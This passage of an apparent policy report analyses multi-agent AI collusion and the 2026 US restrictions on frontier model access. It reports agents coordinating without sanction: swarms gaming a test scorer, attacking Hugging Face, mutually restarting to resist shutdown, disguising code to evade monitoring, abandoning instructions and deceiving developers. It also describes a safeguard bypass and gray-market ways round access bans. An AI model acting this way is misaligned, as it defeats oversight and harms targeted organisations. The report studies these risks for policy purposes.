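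The same problem can affect shutdown. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible. Imagine two agents that keep a website running. Each stops when its operator tells it to, but also has instructions to restart its partner if the partner stops. Both pass a shutdown test when the operator tests them separately, but when they run together they keep restarting each other unless the operator stops both at once.

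People can exploit this gap on purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used Claude to divide an espionage campaign into tasks that each looked harmless on their own and give them to subagents. That was misuse, but a monitor that reads each agent's record separately could miss unsanctioned coordination for the same reason. Anderson also cites Makins and colleagues, who found that such monitoring fails against attacks split among several agents.

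### What coordination adds to capability

Agents that cooperate are more dangerous if they can do things that the same number of agents could not do separately. Anthropic tested this with the group of 45 agents that searched open-source software for security flaws. These agents could share findings on a forum and choose where to look among 15 projects. In the comparison group, each agent worked independently on an assigned part of the code. Both groups ran on Claude Mythos Preview but used different numbers of tokens.

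| | Coordinated swarm | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The swarm looks about three times as efficient as the independent agents, and much of that advantage may have come from its freedom to search outside the core code. The independent agents had to search the core code, but roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were elsewhere. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core code, the two methods seemed comparable per token. The groups found only 12 flaws in common, so using both methods would find more than using either alone.

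The July message board is more worrying, since METR's investigators think agents used it to achieve things that a single agent probably could not have. One example is the scripts that reported on the scorer. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and could no longer act, so an agent working alone could not have learned from what its script detected. The investigators' conclusion is still a judgement, because there was no comparison group of isolated agents. They also worry that the AI model they used to read the transcripts may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

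The two findings are compatible. Agents can search separate parts of a program without help, but an attack on a company has steps that depend on one another, so one agent may need a password that another has stolen. Anderson adds that many agents working in parallel can do more before defenders respond.

Coordination can also make agents perform worse. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four pointed to the wrong option, so the agents had to share what each knew privately to find the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other Claude models chose correctly 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

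Larger projects had similar problems. When Anthropic told swarms of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game, agents running older models proposed hundreds of changes that never reached the shared code. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mostly by not editing one another's files. Sonnet 5 was the only model that shared work without losing much of it, and even its games were poor.

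### When agents fight instead

Compatible goals seem to matter at least as much as a shared model in whether agents coordinate. In an Anthropic experiment, three Claude agents had to rewrite the same software in different languages, and they sabotaged one another because only one language could win. This is evidence that copies of a model don't always side with each other, despite their similarity and subagent training. In July, by contrast, agents with different tasks could all benefit from the same trick.

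Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. In one elaborate case of sabotage, an agent running on Opus 4.6 planned to disguise its program, written in the language Rust, as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. Anthropic suspects that older models kept escalating because they failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

Even a truce could be unsanctioned coordination. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a speed contest between the programming languages. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem fair but favour Rust, and the losing agents abandoned their instructions. Together, the agents had decided a question that was up to the people who gave those instructions.

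This makes training difficult. Anderson warns that a model trained to cooperate may follow a swarm too readily, while one trained to compete may exploit other agents or refuse to give up its goal. If developers instead reward each agent for its share of a team's success, agents may learn to claim credit for work they did not do. Anderson expects adding another AI model as a judge to help only a little, because agents that still benefit from bad behaviour may learn to hide it.

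### Do rogue swarms become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they form from. An agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit others. If agents in a swarm occasionally acquire new goals, the more ambitious goals should also spread further, because agents that hold them want more influence. A developer that shuts swarms down will leave behind those best at hiding and persisting, and Anderson expects these to be more ambitious too.

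Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly argues that an ambitious goal might need to arise only once, perhaps by chance, before one agent passed it on to others through shared memory.

Anderson acknowledges that the July attack is mixed evidence. The agents looked for help when they were stuck, as he would expect, but they were stuck on a test. Their goal also never grew beyond passing it. But their methods escalated greatly, which suggests that a swarm can cause serious harm without an ambitious goal.

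The claim about survival is also uncertain. Anderson notes that agents built a new message board after OpenAI had unknowingly cleared the first. This could mean that the tendency to form swarms persists, but similar agents facing the same problem might simply have had the same idea. Persistence also wouldn't show ambition, since a swarm could go to great lengths to hide and still want only to pass a test. Anderson suggests that records of such incidents could enter future models' training data and make swarms more likely, though he does not expect a large effect.

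One swarm is not enough evidence to answer the question. Most of the board's agents stopped running within four days, which may have been too little time for their goals to change.

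## How have governments restricted access to frontier models, and why?

In 2026, American officials limited access to frontier models because they feared that foreign militaries and criminals would use them for hacking. No official has publicly cited agent collusion as a reason. The directive that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models came a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

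It also came ten days after President Trump had signed an order that ruled out compulsory licences for new AI models.

### The executive order of 2 June

Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but called off the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS. The draft he rejected would have let the government examine a new model for up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version Trump signed allows up to 30 days.

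The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order signed by President Trump, describes a voluntary process for giving the government early access to frontier models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

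### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Within three days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Press reports summarised in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) say that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted the government, and that senior officials told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the NSA had verified the problem.

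The two sides disagree about what happened next. An administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). A source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

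At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

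Americans in the United States could legally have kept using both models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign, even a check that caught 99% of them would have left a million people with unlawful access.

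Opposition grew quickly, and by 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions about his evidence and legal authority, including whether other public models had the same capability (Members of Congress' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

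### How the legal tool works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian products that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these controls, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

The bureau usually controls an item by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers.

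Under a licence requirement, a company must stop the transactions until it receives permission. This is not formally a ban, since the company can apply. The deemed-export rule extended the requirement to foreigners in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff.

Lutnick relied on two powers. One, in the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the government to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia.

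Several things about this use of the law were new:

- The department had never before controlled a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, according to Mayer Brown. A rule issued in January 2025 under President Biden had covered weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.
- It treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands.
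- It applied a power tied to particular countries to every foreigner in the world.
- It had never used its power over emerging technologies in this way before, an export control expert told Reuters, whose report appears in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The second point is the most doubtful legally. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) separates three things the government might control: a model's weights, its answers, and all access to it. The weights are the clearest case, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign staff but not its ordinary users. Answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. To control all access, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were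 too weak to block such answers. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible but the facts unclear.

The essay in Harvard Law Review is more sceptical. A foreign national counts as receiving an export only if someone "releases" technology to them, and a Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The department might reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, or training another model on its answers. But the essay notes that the rules on deemed exports exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. If sharing object code is not a controlled release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why sharing a model's answers should be one because of distillation.

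Congress has also acted as if existing law did not cover remote use. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to such use. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the directive in court on 23 June, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. The department withdrew the directive a week later.

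The House members had also asked whether other agencies had reviewed the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that none had and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government therefore imposed a worldwide restriction through a process designed for notifying individual exporters.

### Partial release and withdrawal

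Anthropic's staff met officials in person or online almost every day after the directive. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed the company to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The list had more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). About 200 firms had used an earlier version of Mythos through Anthropic's own vetting programme, Project Glasswing, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

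Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. Keeping it offline makes some sense if the aim was to help defenders first, since the approved organisations run or protect critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 had been open to anyone.

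On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments that Anthropic had made:

- to look for security risks in its models and address them
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Frenkel and Swanson of the *New York Times*.

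Anthropic also gave Fable 5 a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, trained to recognise the technique that Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often, sending them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

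The new safeguard applies to both Americans and foreigners. That fits the problem better than the directive did, because a way around a model's safeguards works regardless of the user's nationality. The government may have targeted foreigners mainly because export law gave it a quick way to act.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

By then the White House had also asked OpenAI, without a legal order, to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. The request came from two offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

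OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, because the process keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limited release as a short-term step because it believed this was "the strongest path to broader availability".

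The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, then examined the model with help from OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light", but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)).

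The official was right that OpenAI had no legal duty to wait. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline, so it had some reason to take the government's request seriously. Kessler made the connection himself in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

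### Who has chosen the users since July?

The White House went further in mid-July and began deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the members of their own trusted access programmes, but one of the sources said these choices would now need explicit government approval.

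The White House reportedly controlled access to models through Gold Eagle, a programme it had launched that week to find and fix software flaws together with companies. Trump's June order called for such a clearinghouse but gave it no role in choosing who could use a model. If CNBC's sources are right, the White House has taken on more power than the order describes. A White House official denied this and said decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

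Outsiders cannot easily check either account. On 4 August, officials showed their framework for reviewing new models to Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others, but did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the public does not know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are. Conner found in mid-October that the framework was still unpublished.

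In November, Anthropic made Fable 5.2 generally available and let organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for Mythos 5.2, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. As was the case before the June directive, the public gets a version with strong safeguards, and vetted organisations can get one with fewer.

### What reasons did American officials give?

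Officials gave several reasons for the June directive. Anonymous sources gave another, as well as the reason listed here for the limits on GPT-5.6.

| Reason | Measure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign military intelligence might obtain the models | June directive | Lutnick, in his letter |
| Users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards | June directive | Unnamed officials and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser |
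| The "dissemination of the model" was risky | June directive | Kessler, before a House committee |
| A partner had close links to China | June directive | Unnamed sources in press reports |
| The model had "Mythos-like" hacking ability | GPT-5.6 limits | An unnamed source who spoke to Axios |

The risk of foreign military use is the best-documented reason because it appears in the letter. But Lutnick did not explain what evidence he had or how a military would use the models. The power he relied on requires such a risk, so he had to cite one even if his main concern was something else.

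One possible explanation is concern about China. Semafor reported that officials worried about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too closely tied to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* warns that reports of this motive rest on anonymous sources. If this was the main worry, the flaw in Fable 5 was largely irrelevant, since a partner with Mythos would already have the version with fewer safeguards.

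The bypass is the reason officials discussed most. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. An official told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had used the bypass to unlock Mythos's full hacking abilities.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The technique mainly involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a similar weakness would halt almost all new releases in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

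After studying Amazon's report, Anthropic tested whether other models could find the same flaws, and three less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, did. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tested could reproduce that code. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from these results, but they are specific enough for others to check. They suggest that the reported technique gave a foreign attacker little that was not already available, though officials may have seen something more serious.

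The models' hacking ability alone is a broader reason for the restrictions. It better explains why the government also limited GPT-5.6, since nobody had reported a bypass of that model. On the day of the directive, an official told Axios that Anthropic's models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. On this view, a delay gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can find them. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

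Some observers suspected that the June directive was meant to punish Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then labelled it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive, and that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later weaken the idea that punishing Anthropic was the only motive. But the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch, whereas it sent Anthropic a legal order after its own.

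### Distillation and the September advisory

On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation lets a company copy a model without stealing its weights.

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that the US government saw it as the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

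Distillation gives a government a reason to care about who can use a model, since the answers to even harmless questions can help a competitor copy it. But the advisory accused companies of copying models without limiting anyone's access, and it came more than two months after the June directive ended. Harvard Law Review described distillation as an argument the Commerce Department might make in court, but Lutnick's letter is not known to have mentioned it.

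### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies that would require permission to export, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims and said most AI technology could still be exported freely.

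The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not their use through websites, apps or APIs. For example, a developer would need a licence to install a restricted Chinese model on the servers of a bank in Lyon, but not to let the bank's staff send questions to the model on the developer's servers in China. The June directive treated such remote use as an export too.

The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers, so anyone who has downloaded an open-weight Chinese model could keep using it. Later open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process, which could give the government some say over future releases.

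The final list will determine which technologies need a licence. Until it takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft is the closest foreign parallel to the American controls, but it restricts the movement of technology and does not reserve models for Chinese users. Some European lawmakers responded to the June directive by calling for the European Union to secure its own supply of AI. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but such testing does not determine who can use a model.

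### Has any official cited agent collusion?

None of the public reasons for these restrictions is about agents cooperating without being told to. The reasons given for the American limits are about what people might do with a model or which foreign organisations might obtain it. China's draft covers agent technology, but its reported aim is to prevent misuse.

The first American measures came before the July attack, so it cannot have caused them. Lutnick sent his directive on 12 June and withdrew it on 30 June, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, after Kessler's testimony and CNBC's report on the White House. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, but the OpenAI leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know this, and there is no sign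 that the government did.

Trump's executive order mentions AI agents once, in a passage on misuse that directs prosecutors to pursue people who use them to obtain data illegally. The order calls for a classified test of hacking ability but not for a test of how agents behave in groups.

Officials could have cited collusion as early as August, when they presented their framework to the companies. In her report on that meeting, Forlini gave the Hugging Face attack as her own reason for doubting a secret process and did not attribute it to an official. The framework is unpublished, so it may contain concerns that the public has not seen.

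State officials have responded to the attack more directly. California is suing to change how OpenAI tests and supervises its agents, and the 15 states that wrote to the company in August wanted more transparency. Neither response would limit OpenAI's models to American users.

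## Would limiting models to domestic users prevent agent collusion?

A domestic-only access rule would have done little to stop the agents that coordinated without being asked to in 2026. Most of them appear to have belonged to OpenAI, an American company that was training and testing its own models. The rule would be more likely to reduce misuse by foreign users, but it would have to keep them out, and Anthropic's ban on users in China has often failed to do that.

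### The case for the rule

No official has publicly proposed such a rule as a remedy for swarms. The strongest argument for one has four premises:

1. A swarm can do more harm than the same agents could do separately.
2. Foreign users are likelier than domestic users to direct a swarm to do harm, or are beyond the reach of domestic courts if they do.
3. The rule would keep frontier models from those users.
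4. Nothing else those users can get is as good.

If all four premises are true, the rule would reduce the harm that people do with swarms. That would not show that the rule prevents collusion, because the second premise is about users who give harmful orders. To cover swarms that collude without being told to, the argument also needs evidence that these swarms mostly belong to foreign users, or that foreign users supervise their agents less carefully.

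The first premise is probably true of attacks, but less clearly true of searching for software flaws, where Anthropic's swarm did about as well per token as independent agents working on the same code. Anderson suggests that a group can gain more in a real attack, because one agent can tell another what kind of flaw to look for and they can combine what they find. He also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

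Agents also let a few people work very fast. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, describes one such case. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all the work.

### Foreign operators and the reach of the law

The best evidence for the second premise is the espionage campaign by GTG-1002, which Anthropic identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. The agents sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators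 had to check their results.

Other groups have since adopted this way of working. Anthropic's 2026 report describes Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in the city of Changsha, who targeted about 50 organisations. They used what Anthropic calls "agent swarms", in which a lead agent divided the work among many others. Two of the operators were undergraduates. Another group, whose methods resemble those of Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

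These cases don't show that foreign users are more likely to do harm than domestic ones. Anthropic picked them because they were notable or new, and it sees only what people do with its own models. A fair comparison would need the number of harmful users and the total number of users in each group. The operators also don't all appear to be from rival states. Two of the cases involved French speakers, who could live in an allied country.

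The claim about courts is stronger. When Anthropic discovered GTG-1002, it banned the accounts, warned victims and contacted the authorities. A government that sponsors hackers is unlikely to hand them over for trial. By contrast, California has been able to sue OpenAI. An operator that expects to pay for damage caused by its agents has a reason to supervise them, whether or not it intended the damage. Accountability is therefore the best reason to think the rule might reduce unsanctioned coordination as well as misuse.

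But nationality is only a rough guide to who is accountable. An American court can seize the New York assets of a French bank, while an American living in Russia may be out of its reach. OpenAI was fully subject to American courts in July, but that did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The lawsuit may make the company more careful, with or without a limit on foreign users.

### Can a rule keep foreign users out?

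Anthropic already excludes some countries through its terms of service. By September 2025, companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were not permitted to use its commercial services, according to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster. On 4 September, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from excluded places were still getting in, for example through subsidiaries abroad, and it extended the ban to companies more than 50% owned by entities in those places. In mid-September, it detected GTG-1002.

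The campaign shows why a government might want to keep hostile users away from a model, but also that such users can reach one despite a ban.

Many people get around the ban by buying access from a reseller. Some resellers run relay services, known as "transfer stations", that forward requests from people in excluded countries. These services open accounts under false identities or use stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. A request sent with a stolen key appears to come from the key's owner, who may well be American. In one of Anthropic's cases, a single French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys.

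Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of distillation and attributes to it more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

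Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also seen attackers use resold access. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that on 24 November the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The agency attributed the attacks' low cost largely to attack software that anyone can obtain, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

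Better identity checks would help, but a check has to be extremely good to stop someone who keeps trying. If a check catches 99% of false accounts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one account (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and a single account can run many agents. The check would still make large-scale use more expensive, since the operator would have to replace each account the developer finds and bans.

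A law might work better than a company's terms of service. Using relays to reach Claude from China breaks neither American nor Chinese law, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. An access rule could add penalties for resellers in the United States and for developers that do not check their customers. But the rule would deter few of the people that the second premise describes. A hacker beyond the reach of American courts has no more reason to fear an American penalty for using a false account than the existing penalty for hacking, so the rule would have to rely on developers' checks to keep such people out.

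Buyers of resold access also do not always get the model they pay for. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a test by CISPA, a German research centre, of a relay that offered a version of Google's Gemini. The model behind the relay scored 37% on a set of medical questions, while the version Google sells scored 83.82%. Anthropic found a reseller that secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model while stealing their Claude logins. A foreign operator who depends on resellers may therefore get a weaker swarm than expected.

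The best evidence that restrictions can work comes from models with few users. Anthropic found no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor Mythos Preview, which were never open to the public. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but none worked. These results support keeping a model within a small group. They are weaker evidence for a nationality rule, which could leave a model open to hundreds of millions of Americans, and a criminal might steal any of their keys.

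### Open-weight models and a head start

The fourth premise is that excluded users would have nothing as good. Yet the attacks Anthropic describes did not need its best models. Nearly all the misuse in its 2026 report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only known case involving the more capable Fable or Mythos models was distillation. Fable's stronger safeguards may partly explain this, but Fable 5 also came out only in June, so criminals had little time to use it before the reporting period ended.

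Foreign users could turn to open-weight models, which no American rule can block. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, can compete with the latest American models, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (Chivers, 2026) reports that K3 also left the intended confines of a cybersecurity test. It did not attack anyone, but cybersecurity researchers said it had fewer guardrails against cheating than the American models involved in similar incidents. If the rule pushed some foreign users from Fable to K3, their agents would run with fewer safeguards and without Anthropic watching for signs of trouble.

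Resale can also improve open-weight models by giving their developers answers to use for distillation. In Anthropic's research, models distilled from a frontier model did not inherit its safeguards, and they could help with dangerous tasks even when the answers they were trained on contained little about those subjects.

The newest models do have some advantage. On 1 December, the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If attackers had to wait for an equally good open-weight model, defenders could use the new models to fix flaws first. If that wait were eight months, a permanent rule would keep attackers who could not get around it about eight months behind, which would be useful if defenders could fix most newly discovered flaws in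 that time.

Defenders have already made good use of AI. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than 1,000 in one month. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited flaws.

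Defenders got this head start without a nationality rule in force, so it is hard to know how much longer the head start would have been under such a rule. The attacks that the NCSC described later that month exploited familiar weaknesses, and the agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Withholding the newest model does little to stop attackers who can exploit such weaknesses with a cheap one.

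A head start would help even less with unsanctioned coordination, which can begin before a model is released. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on an internal prototype.

### Would the rule have changed what happened?

The table shows how a rule like the June directive would apply to seven incidents if the rule covered foreign nationals everywhere and had no exemptions.

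| Incident | Who ran the agents, and where | Was the model public? | Who was harmed or targeted | Would the rule have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki, May–July 2026 | Probably OpenAI, through rented cloud servers | Unknown | A volunteer-run German website | Probably not |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, in the United States | Mostly not | Hugging Face, and some of its customers | No |
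| OpenAI's own systems, 19 July 2026 | OpenAI, on its own systems | No | OpenAI | No |
| AISI's hacking tests, July 2026 | A British government institute | GPT-5.6 Sol was, Mythos 5 was not | Software developers and other strangers online | Yes, by stopping the test |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Yes | About 30 organisations | Only if it worked better than Anthropic's ban |
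| The Changsha group, 2025–26 | Chinese-speaking operators, probably in China | Yes | About 50 organisations | Only if it worked better than Anthropic's ban |
| Campaign on stolen keys, spring 2026 | One French-speaking activist, location unknown | Yes | European parties, media and think tanks | Probably not |

The agents in the first four incidents coordinated or broke rules without being asked to, while people directed the agents in the other three. The rule would exclude foreign users, but as far as anyone knows, the three incidents involving OpenAI had no foreign users.

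The wiki case is the least certain of these because, as Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) notes, the link to OpenAI rests on what the agents left in public. If the agents belonged to a foreign customer, the rule might have stopped them. The harm also went beyond unwanted pages. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that agents copied an administrator's username, replacing one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one.

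A strict rule might have affected Hugging Face indirectly. The June directive also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's models, so a similar rule for OpenAI would have changed which employees could run the test. It would not have changed the shared software store, the impossible tasks or the missing safeguards, and it might have excluded foreign staff who would have spotted the problem.

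AISI is the exception because its staff are mostly foreigners under American law. Without an exemption, a domestic-user limit would have stopped them from testing either American model, which would have protected the developers whom the Mythos 5 agent tried to deceive. But AISI said its test conditions did not match how the public uses frontier models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI tried to dupe devs in social engineering attack*. An American institute running the same test could have had the same accident. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes the incident as part of a growing problem of control. That problem would remain if all the testers were American.

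Other escapes also began inside American companies. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, broke into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. A rule limiting models to domestic customers would not apply to those environments.

The cases in the table are a small and uneven sample. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI look for such behaviour and publish reports, while a foreign company that lost control of a swarm might never admit it. So the table can show that the rule would have missed the worst known cases, but it can't show that foreign customers' agents never collude.

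### Would fewer agents mean less collusion?

The rule might still help simply by reducing the number of agents that can meet. If any agent can interact with any other, n agents form

n(n − 1) / 2

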